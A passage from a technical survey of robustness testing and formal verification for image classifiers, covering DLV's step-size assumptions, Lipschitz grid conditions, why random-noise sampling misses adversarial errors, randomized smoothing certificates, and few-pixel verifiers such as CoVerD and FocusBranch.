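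The other experiments show the same dependence on the number of activations. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship kept its label as the limit rose in stages from 25 activations, but was classified as a truck at 145. On German traffic signs, the many-path search took about 20 minutes to find a change that made the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. Within seconds, it found one that made the network classify a speed limit of 80 as 30 with 99% confidence.

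The largest test was on VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters that classifies ImageNet photographs. DLV could change up to 20,000 of the 3,211,264 activations in the second layer. The network classified one photograph of a street sign as a bird house after DLV changed 6,346 activations, about 0.2% of the layer. DLV reported another street sign as safe at the full limit of 20,000. Huang and colleagues infer that an error on this sign would take more complex manipulations of more activations. They may be right, but given the MNIST figures, the limit may instead have been too low. The verdict applies to only 0.6% of the layer, and the examples in this test came from the single-path search.

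*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says that the method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, and that it scales to networks such as VGG16. Each claim has a basis, but they apply to different uses of the software. The guarantee requires an exhaustive search with minimal steps, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images. The runs on VGG16 were feasible because DLV searched a small part of one layer in large steps.

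### Whether anyone can know that the steps are minimal

The obvious objection to Theorem 2 is that users cannot tell whether its condition holds. Showing that a step is minimal requires knowing the labels throughout its box, which is the problem the verifier was supposed to solve. Huang and colleagues concede that determining whether a step is minimal is generally intractable for large networks.

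If a step changes one pixel by one grey level, the only storable images in its box are its two ends, so the verifier cannot miss a different label there, whatever the network. Kwiatkowska (2018) gives unit steps as her example of minimal manipulations in the lecture slides *Safety verification for deep neural networks*. If a step changes two pixels at once by one level each, its box contains four storable images and the verifier tests only two, so it can miss a different label at the others. Covering a neighbourhood one pixel and one level at a time means testing every storable image in it, which Huang and colleagues themselves call impractical.

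They answer the objection by refining the steps from layer to layer. Each layer's steps must be able to reproduce those of the layer before, so the number of test points grows as the analysis goes deeper. In a discrete space, the steps cannot be smaller than the unit step. A third theorem shows that if the network is safe under the refined steps in one layer, it is also safe under the coarser steps in the previous layer.

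This makes missed errors less likely but does not remove the objection. The third theorem carries back only safety under a set of manipulations, and extending that to the whole region still takes minimal steps in at least one layer. Pixels have a natural unit step, but activations are real numbers and have none. DLV also enforces refinement only approximately. The result of an old step may fall in the box between two consecutive points on the new chain, instead of on a point, if the two are no further apart than a precision set by the user. That precision was 0.1 for the network in the plane and 1.0 for the image networks, where a whole step on one activation is also 1.0. When DLV reaches the output layer without finding an error, as it did for some MNIST images with up to 40 activations, it has shown safety under its own steps, but extending that result to the whole region remains an assumption.

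### A step size from the network's rate of change

Later work by members of the same group derives the step size from the network's Lipschitz constant. A classifier is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit on how fast its confidence in each label can change as the image changes, and the Lipschitz constant is that maximum rate. All common types of layer are Lipschitz continuous. If the constant is known and the classifier is clearly more confident in one label than in the others at a test point, the label is guaranteed to stay the same within some distance of that point.

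Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, place test images on a regular grid with spacing τ. Let D be the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell. Every image in the neighbourhood is then within D/2 of some grid image. Let g be the lead of the top label over its closest rival at a grid image, and let K be the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink, which is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the two labels. The test images are sufficient if, at every one of them,

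D ≤ 2g / K.

The lead shrinks by at most K × D/2 between a grid image and any image it has to cover. Since K × D/2 is no more than g, no other class can score higher than the predicted one. This serves the same purpose as minimality and requires only the leads at the test images and an upper bound on K.

For an n-pixel image, D is τ under L∞, √n × τ under L2 and n × τ under L1. If the lead is at least 0.6 at every grid image of an MNIST digit and K is 20, D can be at most 0.06. Under L∞, the spacing τ can then also be 0.06, or about 15 grey levels. If K is 20 under L2 instead, τ has to be 28 times smaller, at about 0.002. This is roughly half a grey level, so the grid would be finer than the set of storable images.

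A grid also lets us estimate the critical ε from the previous section, which is the distance to the nearest counterexample. If the closest counterexample on the grid is at distance d, the closest one anywhere is at a distance between d − D/2 and d.

An earlier version of the condition does not hold as stated. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, assume that every image lies within an L1 distance of τ/2 from a grid image. This is false even in two dimensions, where the middle of a cell is at an L1 distance of τ from all four corners. Their condition also uses the smallest difference in confidence between any two images with different labels. For a continuous classifier, this difference can be arbitrarily close to zero because two images on either side of a decision boundary can be almost identical, and the permitted step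 then shrinks to zero. Wu and colleagues' condition avoids both problems by including the number of pixels in D and measuring the lead at each grid image.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu (2020) says of DLV that the existence of a Lipschitz constant can guarantee minimal manipulations. That is correct in principle, but to choose a step size the user needs a known upper bound on the constant. A loose bound is safe but forces smaller steps, and Wu and colleagues note that tight bounds are difficult to estimate. They therefore fix a value of τ and give error bounds that depend on it. If nobody has checked that value against a bound on the constant, the original objection still applies.

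The number of test images is also a problem. In the L∞ example, a neighbourhood of radius 0.12 allows five grid values per pixel, which makes 5^784 grid images, or about 10^548. Knowing the right step size makes the search finite, but still far too long to finish.

### Letting the picture guide the search

Nobody can finish such a search, so it matters where it begins. DLV chooses activations inside the network, whereas Wicker and colleagues choose pixels from the image, so they need no access to the network's internals. They use SIFT, an established algorithm that finds distinctive light and dark spots in an image and gives each a position, a size and a strength. Around each spot they place a bell-shaped probability distribution whose width depends on the spot's size, and they weight these distributions by strength. Pixels near prominent details therefore get a higher probability than those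 in plain background.

They then set up the search as a two-player game. The first player picks a spot, and the second picks pixels near it and makes them lighter or darker. The game ends when the label changes or the image leaves the neighbourhood, and a change of label earns a higher reward the closer the image is to the original. The software uses Monte Carlo tree search, playing many games and choosing moves that have led to high rewards more and more often. In the limit it finds the closest counterexample on the grid. But Wicker and colleagues put the number of game states at roughly 1000^20, or 10^60, even for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so an ordinary run ends long before that and returns an upper limit on the distance to the nearest counterexample. Wu and colleagues add search methods that gradually raise a lower limit at the same time.

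With a limit of one minute per image, the search changed the labels of 1,000 images from each dataset by altering an average of 14.1 values on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. An optimised version of JSMA needed between 17 and 25. An attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which does use the network's internals, needed 8.5 on MNIST. Its figure of 5.8 on CIFAR-10 is for pixels, which each have three colour values, so it isn't directly comparable.

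The method was most effective on a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard photographs. On 1,000 images, changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values changed the network's answer, and each image took about 0.3 seconds. In a second test, the search made the network report a green light on all 500 images that the network hadn't already classified as green, changing an average of 3.23 values.

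These are strong results for finding errors, but they don't test the guarantee. In the experiments, each move set a pixel's values to the minimum or maximum, which is a far larger step than the theory allows. Wicker and colleagues also report that they had not yet found a safe network.

The picture-guided search still has an advantage over DLV in how it chooses manipulations. DLV excludes most activations at the start and never considers them, however long it runs. In the picture-guided search, the bell-shaped distributions give every pixel some chance of selection. Wicker and colleagues introduced them because the spots alone might not reach the whole image. The guidance therefore affects the order of the search but not its eventual scope. If a run stops after a minute, however, it has examined the plain parts of the picture least and can easily miss an error that depends on them.

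## Why sampled random perturbations miss errors

The simplest alternative to a guided search is to add random noise to an image many times and run the classifier on each noisy copy. This works on any network, but every copy can keep its label even when a very small change to the image would fool the classifier, because such changes can be extremely rare among random ones.

### Three kinds of random choice

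People describe a robustness check as random in three different senses.

- **Random perturbations.** The tester draws noisy copies of the image from the perturbation set and runs the classifier only on those.
- **Random pixels.** The tester picks at random which pixels may change, and a verifier then covers every permitted change to those pixels. A proof is complete for the chosen pixels and silent about the others.
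- **Random images.** The tester picks at random which images to verify, as Huang and colleagues did with 500 MNIST digits. This doesn't weaken any single proof. It only adds uncertainty about how many images in the whole dataset would pass.

Only the sampling of perturbations leaves untested images inside the set that the tester meant to cover.

### What a run without failures establishes

The argument against relying on sampled perturbations has three premises.

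Premise 1: The tester draws n perturbations independently from a fixed distribution, and a fraction p of that distribution changes the label.

Premise 2: In images with many pixels, p can be tiny even when an error lies close to the original.

Premise 3: The robustness claim is false if a single image in the set gets a different label.

Conclusion: The claim can be false although all n noisy copies keep their label, and this happens with probability (1 − p)^n.

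If one perturbation in a million causes an error and the tester draws 10,000 at random, the probability that none of them causes an error is 0.999999^10,000, or about 0.99. The tester would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

By the same formula, n draws without a failure would have a probability below 5% if p were larger than about 3/n. So after 10,000 such draws, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.0003. More draws lower this bound, but it never reaches zero.

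If pixel values can be any real numbers, even p = 0 would not quite prove that the set contains no counterexamples. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that counterexamples may lie in a part of the set that has probability zero. For example, an error might occur only when one pixel is exactly 0.5.

### A linear classifier with 784 pixels

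A very simple classifier is enough to support the second premise, which is the surprising one. The classifier multiplies each of 784 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. The sign of the score determines which of two labels the image gets. Suppose an image has a score of 39.2, and each of its pixels can rise or fall by 0.1 without leaving the range from 0 to 1.

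The worst change lowers every pixel with weight +1 by 0.1 and raises every pixel with weight −1 by 0.1. Each pixel then takes 0.1 off the score, for a total of 78.4, so the score falls to −39.2 and the label flips. A change of 0.05 per pixel would be enough to bring the image to the boundary between the labels.

Now suppose we toss a coin for each pixel to decide whether it rises or falls by 0.1. Most of the effects cancel out. The shift in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so the score usually stays between about 34 and 45. To bring the score down to zero, at least 588 of the 784 pixels would have to move in the direction that lowers it, when the expected number is 392. That is 14 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of roughly 10^-46, so no feasible number of draws would find such a case.

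The noisy copies miss the error because they lie in the wrong directions, not because they are too close to the original. The nearest point on the boundary is at an L2 distance of 39.2/√784 = 1.4 from the original, and every noisy copy is at distance 2.8, twice as far. For random noise to typically produce a shift of 39.2, it would have to move each pixel by 1.4, which is more than the difference between black and white.

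Random signs can also miss errors that don't look like noise. If all the weights were +1, the worst change would be to darken the whole picture uniformly by 0.1. A tester who tried uniform darkening would find the error at once, but one who drew random signs would still have only about a 10^-46 chance of finding it on each draw.

### The √d result and its conditions

In the example, the typical random change has to be 28 times as long as the shortest harmful one, and 28 is the square root of 784. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove a general version in *Robustness of classifiers*. They measure how far an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes. For a linear classifier with d input values, this distance is, with high probability, of the order of √d times the distance to the nearest error.

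The constants are loose for a single random direction. With two labels, the theorem guarantees with 70% probability that the distance lies between about 0.3 and 33 times the √d estimate. The upper limit is high because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary. Even at the lower limit, the image in the 784-pixel example would have to move almost nine times as far in a random direction as it would to reach the nearest error.

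For other classifiers, the result needs the boundary between each pair of nearby labels to be smooth and almost flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at its most curved point, from either side, without crossing it. For one random direction, 784 inputs and 80% probability, the theorem requires this radius to be more than four million times the distance to the nearest error. Nobody can check this on a real network. Fawzi and colleagues found the curvature too hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in these slices looked nearly flat except where those of two different pairs of labels met.

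The better evidence that the result applies to real networks comes from an experiment in which Fawzi and colleagues picked m random directions and searched for the shortest combination of them that changed the label. The theory predicts a distance of √(d/m) times the distance to the nearest error. They tested four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each and m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. All of these measurements used more than one direction, so the √d figure for pure noise rests partly on extrapolation.

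The experiment also suggests that randomly chosen pixels can expose errors if the verifier searches for the worst-case change to them. When m is one hundredth of d, a worst-case search finds an error at only ten times the minimum distance. In one demonstration, the directions were randomly placed and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and a combination too faint to see made a network label the picture "pineapple". With the linear classifier, a verifier can pick any 400 of the 784 pixels, consider every change of up to 0.1 to each, and find one that changes the label, because 400 × 0.1 is more than the 39.2 needed. Random changes to all 784 pixels practically never do so. Any 400 pixels are enough here because every pixel matters equally. If a classifier relied on a few pixels, a random selection could leave them out.

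The gap occurs with more than one type of noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed a clear difference between robustness to random noise and to worst-case changes. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to several other types of noise, including noise that changes only some of the inputs.

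### What error rates in noise reveal

It would be wrong to conclude that noise tests carry no information about nearby errors. A tester can turn the noise up until failures become common and work backwards. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, do this with Gaussian noise, which adds to each input value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier with an error rate of μ in this noise, the distance to the nearest error is exactly

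−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, is at distance 5.54. So an error that about 300 random draws would probably reveal implies another one more than 20 times closer to the original.

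The method also works on the 784-pixel classifier. Noise with σ = 0.1 would never produce an error in practice, but with σ = 0.6 about 1% of the copies would fail (ignoring the limits on pixel values). A tester could correctly infer a distance of 1.4 from that failure rate.

Real networks follow the formula fairly well. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and co-authors found the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction, but the formula can be badly wrong for a single image. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From this rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could target any wrong label,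 caused the network to label the photograph "indri" at a distance of only 0.024.

One part of the argument holds for any classifier. If the classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is μ, and μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is only an upper bound, and it applies to distances from the noisy images, not from the original. Failures in noise therefore prove that errors are nearby, but the absence of failures does not rule out nearby errors.

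On MNIST, noise tests would rank two networks in the wrong order. A well-known network trained to withstand small L∞ changes withstands them much better than an ordinary network. Yet with pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, it classified 27.5% of the digits correctly, against 81.4% for the ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% correctly and the ordinary network 96.9%. Ford and colleagues explain that the first network's boundary is far from linear, because the network seems to have learned to apply a threshold to the pixel values.

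Noise tests are still useful for exposing weak defences. Ford and colleagues re-examined several published defences for ImageNet classifiers. These had appeared to work only because standard attacks failed to find the remaining errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test, which takes little compute, could have revealed the problem. Such tests measure how often a classifier fails in a given kind of noise, which gives a rough estimate of how close an error is likely to be.

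### Estimating rare failure rates

Some users can accept a failure rate of one in a million. They reject the third premise because they want to know how probable a failure is when the changes are random, not whether any failure exists. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue that inputs in use mostly come from distributions that no adversary controls. They call a network probabilistically robust if it is robust with at least a chosen probability for inputs drawn from such a distribution.

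Plain sampling can estimate failure probabilities, but it needs many samples when they are small. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *SCARCE*, estimating a failure probability p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p samples. If p is 10^-5, one estimate requires ten million runs of the classifier.

Webb and co-authors reduce the cost with a technique called multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies and measure how close each is to failing, by comparing the score of the original label with that of its strongest rival.
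2. Keep the tenth that are closest to failing, and use the score of the last one kept as a cut-off.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back across the cut-off.
4. Repeat until the copies start to fail, and multiply the fractions kept along the way.

Each round contributes a factor of about 0.1, so the method would need about 46 rounds to reach the 10^-46 of the linear example. With 1,000 small steps per copy in each round, that is around 5 × 10^8 runs of the classifier instead of 10^46. The method needs fewer runs because it is a random search in which later samples depend on earlier results, which the first premise rules out.

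The clearest comparison between splitting and plain sampling uses a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network isn't an image classifier, but exact verifiers had already settled 500 claims about it, of which 172 were false. Plain sampling found no counterexample for eight of the 172, even with ten billion random draws per claim. Splitting found counterexamples for all 172, usually in about three seconds per claim, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough to compare.

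Any failure that splitting finds is a real counterexample. If it finds none, the estimate eventually falls below a preset threshold (e^-250, or about 10^-109, in one MNIST experiment) and the software returns zero. That zero doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, and Webb and colleagues themselves say that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more when there is an effective adversary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add that the estimates seem to lack a formal guarantee of being right with high probability.

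SCARCE provides a guarantee of this kind, under an assumption about the estimates in each round. It also replaces the hand-made measure of closeness to failure with one learned from examples. On MNIST, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a tuned version of the older method. However, the guarantee only limits how far the estimate can exceed the true failure probability, so the estimate could still be too low. SCARCE also needs examples of failures to learn from, and may rank an unfamiliar kind of failure as harmless.

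*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) avoids sampling error by calculating a lower bound on the probability that the label stays the same under noise, rather than estimating that probability from samples. The method bounds the network's score with linear formulas, which make the calculation easy for Gaussian noise. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem according to whether a chosen ReLU unit's input is positive or negative, and tries again. It can prove that the label stays the same with at least a given probability. In the paper's tests this was 0.95, so up to one noisy copy in 20 may still be misclassified even when the proof succeeds.

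*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* accepts statistical guarantees as a form of verification where mathematical proof is hard to achieve. Calling them verification is harmless if the reported result includes the sampling distribution and the failure rate. A failure rate of 10^-6 under uniform noise does not imply the same rate on the road, because the changes caused by cameras and weather are not uniformly distributed in a norm ball.

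### How randomised smoothing obtains a worst-case guarantee

Randomised smoothing turns random draws into a guarantee for every image in a neighbourhood, but only by replacing the base classifier f, which can be any classifier, with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The ideal version of g uses the exact probability of each label instead of a finite number of votes.

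Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, where p_A is more than half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same label for every image within the L2 radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies get the winning label, R is about 1.16.

The proof compares the distributions of noisy images around x and around a changed image x + δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the distributions largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Among all base classifiers with the same share p_A at x, the share falls most for the one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < R. Every other base classifier with share p_A at x has at least as large a share at x + δ.

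Rare errors by the base classifier f do not break the guarantee for the smoothed classifier g, which returns the label f gives most often to noisy copies of an image. Suppose f mislabels one noisy copy of x in a million, and one of the mislabelled images lies very close to x. Then f is not robust around x, and smoothing does not change that. But g still gives the nearby image the original label, because f assigns that label to nearly all noisy copies of it.

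In practice, g's share p_A has to be estimated. Cohen and co-authors use 100 draws to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share, with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 agree, this limit is only 0.99993, so sampling cannot show that the failure rate is zero. The theorem allows for a nonzero rate, and the remaining uncertainty only limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Like the other sampling methods, the procedure can be wrong by chance, here with a probability of at most 0.1% per image.

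Randomized smoothing made guarantees possible for networks that other methods could not handle. With σ = 0.25, a smoothed ImageNet classifier was correct and certified within L2 radius 0.5 on 49% of the 500 test images. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. At radius 3, the best classifier was correct and certified on 12% of the images, and it classified only 44% correctly when they were unperturbed.

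For a two-class linear classifier, g and f give identical answers, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. In the 784-pixel example, noise with σ = 0.6 gives a winning share of about 99% and hence the correct radius of 1.4. This calculation is equivalent to Ford and colleagues' formula because Φ⁻¹(0.99) = −Φ⁻¹(0.01). For a neural network, R is easy to misinterpret because it is a rough estimate of the distance from the image to f's nearest error, but a guaranteed minimum for g. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses that the certificate applies to the smoothed rule, and notes that the certified radii are typically conservative.

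Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to deploy g and compute the votes for each prediction. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 draws took 0.15 seconds, and the software returned no answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 draws, this fell to 1%. An attacker can also make the software return no answer more often by pushing an image towards a tie without leaving the certified radius.

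The choice of noise also determines the neighbourhood. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as converting class separation under Gaussian noise into a guarantee over an L2 ball. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger set containing this ball if they know only f's vote shares. A user who wants a different neighbourhood has to change the noise. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) do this by shaping the noise to the variation among similar images.

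## Salt-and-pepper noise and exhaustive checks of a few changed pixels

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels pure white ("salt") or pure black ("pepper") and leaves the rest unchanged. In the usual version, the noise replaces each pixel independently with probability p, called the density, and a replaced pixel is equally likely to become white or black. The result looks like the specks that a faulty sensor or a transmission error leaves on a picture.

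To check robustness to this noise, a tester can draw noisy images at some density and run the classifier on them. Alternatively, a verifier can try to prove that every image differing from the original in at most k pixels keeps the original's label. The second method does not use the density, and it covers rare images as well as typical ones.

### What the samples leave out

At a density of 10%, salt-and-pepper noise hits about 78 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, usually between 60 and 95. Fewer visibly change, because most of the background is already black and setting a black pixel to black has no effect. If four-fifths of the pixels are black, fewer than 50 change on average. That may still make a thin digit hard to read, and if a person can't read the digit, a change in the classifier's label isn't clearly an error.

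The same samples almost never change only a few pixels. The probability that 10% noise changes three pixels or fewer is about 10^-31. A sample that changes 78 pixels includes 76,076 sets of three, about 0.1% of all those in the image, but it doesn't test any of them alone because it changes all 78 pixels together. If turning three pixels white makes the classifier label a 1 as a 7, changing another 75 could easily hide the effect.

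A tester who cares about small changes can draw them directly, by picking three pixels at random and setting each to black or white. The number of cases is

(784 × 783 × 782 / 6) × 2³ = 80,007,984 × 8 = 640,063,872.

If exactly one of these cases causes an error, 10,000 random draws have about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of finding it. Even if 1,000 of the cases cause errors, the chance of finding at least one is only about 1.6%.

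With three changed pixels and two colours, sampling is unnecessary because a computer testing 100,000 images per second could check all 640 million cases in under two hours. At that speed, four pixels would take about a month and five about 25 years.

Checking only black and white pixels also leaves out every shade of grey. This doesn't matter for a linear classifier, because the worst value of each pixel is always at one end of its range, but a neural network can be right at both ends and wrong at a grey in between. Trying all 255 other values for each pixel in every choice of three pixels would take about 10^15 cases. Few-pixel verifiers therefore let the changed pixels take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the perturbation set an L0 ball of radius k. This set suits Albarghouthi's example of a 7 with one white dot in the background, because the L0 ball of radius 1 contains that image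 but not the all-white one.

### Checking large groups of pixels

An MNIST digit has about 16 billion possible sets of four pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents CoVerD, a verifier that covers all of them without listing them. It builds on an earlier tool, Calzone, and on the fact that a proof for a group of pixels also holds for every smaller set within it. For example, a proof that no change to 34 particular pixels can alter the label also covers changes to any four of them.

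The verifier therefore needs a collection of groups such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one group. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering. A small example has seven pixels, of which any two may change. There are 21 pairs, but seven groups of three are enough to cover them:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Every pair appears in one of these groups. Pixels 4 and 7, for instance, are both in the fourth.

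The procedure then works as follows:

1. Take a group from the covering, let its pixels vary freely between 0 and 1, and hold all the other pixels at their original values.
2. Run a fast verifier on this set of images. CoVerD uses GPUPoly, which can prove robustness but can also fail on a set that is in fact robust.
3. If the proof succeeds, go on to the next group. If it fails, replace the group with smaller groups that together contain all of its k-pixel subsets, and check those.
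4. If the proof fails for a group of exactly k pixels, run a slower exact solver, which either proves the claim or returns a counterexample.

A proof can fail for a large group even when the permitted set contains no error, because GPUPoly's bounds may be too loose or an error may require more than k changed pixels. Splitting the group eventually resolves both problems, so a run that finishes gives a definite answer for the whole L0 ball.

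The running time depends heavily on the initial number of groups. Geometric constructions give coverings with very few groups, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784, the number of pixels, is not one of them. CoVerD starts from a covering of a larger number of points, picks 784 of them at random to represent the pixels, and deletes the rest from every group. Any k pixels that shared a group before the deletion still share it afterwards, so the random choice can affect the running time but can't leave a set of k pixels uncovered.

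In one run in the paper, on an MNIST digit with four changed pixels, CoVerD first tried GPUPoly on random groups of different sizes. GPUPoly verified 94% of groups of 34 pixels but only 66% of groups of 41. CoVerD chose a covering with 292,561 groups averaging 34 pixels over one with 137,561 groups averaging 41, because it predicted that more failed proofs would make the second slower overall. The analysis took 23.49 minutes on eight graphics processors. It made 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, 44% of them for the original groups and the rest for smaller groups after splits, and never needed the exact solver. At about 16 milliseconds per call, the same processors would have needed about a year to check the 16 billion sets of four pixels one by one.

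On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. Shapira and colleagues also tried harder problems with five or six changed pixels, on three networks and up to ten images each. CoVerD finished 73% of these within five hours, and proved robustness to six changed pixels in some cases within 42 minutes.

### Limiting the changes inside a group

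When CoVerD checks a 34-pixel group, it allows all 34 pixels to change at once, although the claim being verified allows only four to change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, remove most of this excess by building the limit on changed pixels into the bounds.

Suppose part of a network computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, where each input can range from −1 to 1 and the original inputs are −0.3, 0 and 0.65. The original value is 3.95. Changing the first input can lower it by at most 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. If all three may change, the lowest possible value is −12. If only two may change, the verifier subtracts only the two largest drops and gets −10.6. In the paper's example network, subtracting only the largest drops raises the lower bound on the final output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output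 is never negative.

The tighter bounds made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems, but they don't replace the splitting into groups. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied the bounds to whole images with just one changed pixel, they proved none of the claims for a CIFAR-10 network. Calzone had already shown that 61 of the 70 images this network classified correctly were robust to any one-pixel change. For the other nine, changing a single pixel could change the label.

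The experiments also show that the volume of a perturbation set is a poor guide to how hard the set is to verify. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared their bounds with bounds over a simpler shape that contains the L0 ball. In high dimensions, this shape has almost the same volume as the smallest convex set around the ball, but its sharp corners extend far outside the range of valid images. The bounds over this shape were much looser, and with more than four changed pixels they were worse even than bounds computed by letting every pixel in the group change.

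*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), a newer verifier, adds another way to divide the problem. It can select one pixel that may change and let up to k − 1 others change anywhere in the image. With five changed pixels, one successful proof covers all 15.5 billion sets that contain the selected pixel. If the proof fails, FocusBranch selects a second pixel, and so on. It first samples both kinds of division and chooses the one it estimates will be faster.

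Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on up to 100 images each. They first ran an attack, or used earlier results, to exclude images with a known counterexample. The counts in the table cover the remaining cases, each being one image on one network. The time limit was 30 minutes for all but the largest network.

| Pixels that may change | Sets of that size in a 28 × 28 image | Cases to prove | Proved by the tool of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen | Proved by FocusBranch |
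|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 954 | 950 | 952 |
| 4 | 16 billion | 849 | 782 | 839 |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 740 | 375 | 641 |
| 6 | 320 trillion | 646 | 131 | 367 |

The original CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 five-pixel cases. The new way of dividing the problem accounts for only part of the improvement. On one network, the original CoVerD proved 31 of 70 five-pixel cases, FocusBranch restricted to the older kind of division proved 56, and the full version proved 61. Much of the gain on that network probably comes from a faster implementation, which checks many groups in one batch.

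Eleven of the networks, all trained on digits or small pictures of clothing, appear in every row of the table. Between them they classified 1,058 images correctly, but 412 of these (39%) were excluded because the attack had found a counterexample with at most six changed pixels. Changing six pixels usually leaves a digit readable, so most of these counterexamples are probably genuine errors.

These networks are all small, and the method becomes harder to use on larger ones. On the largest network tested, which had 34,688 units, Deng and colleagues tried only three changed pixels and proved eight of nine cases, allowing an hour for each. Reusing parts of one group's proof for other groups might also save time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that reuse with fixed settings sometimes slowed verification, by up to 14%. Their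 tool uses a small sample to determine whether and where to reuse proofs, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as reuse with fixed settings.

### When a random seed picks the pixels

One benchmark in the verification competition instead uses a random seed, a number that starts a random number generator, to determine which pixels may change. It uses VGG-16, the very large network from Huang and colleagues' biggest test. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the benchmark to test whether verifiers could handle networks of this size. According to Ladner and colleagues, its problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Entrants in 2026 included α,β-CROWN and ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales.

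Suppose the seed selects a set A of pixels. A proof then establishes that

for every permitted change to the pixels in A, the label stays the same.

CoVerD and FocusBranch prove a stronger kind of claim:

for every set A of k pixels, and every change to the pixels in A, the label stays the same.

The first claim does not cover a change to any pixel outside A. A VGG-16 input image is 224 × 224, so it has 50,176 pixels and about 2 × 10^13 sets of three. A proof for one randomly selected set of three does not cover the other sets, except for changes confined to pixels they share with it.

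Repeating the test with new seeds strengthens the evidence only slowly. By the sampling bound from the previous section, if proofs succeed for 20 independently selected pixel sets, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of sets contain an error. An attacker who can choose the pixels can still succeed if even one set contains an error.

The benchmark is still suitable for comparing verifiers. Every tool gets the same problems, and a counterexample is a real change of label no matter how the seed chose the pixels. At the upper end of the range, all the input values may change, so a proof covers a full L∞ ball. But when only a few pixels are selected, a proof shows much more about the verifier's ability to handle a large network than about the classifier's robustness.

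### Patches instead of scattered pixels

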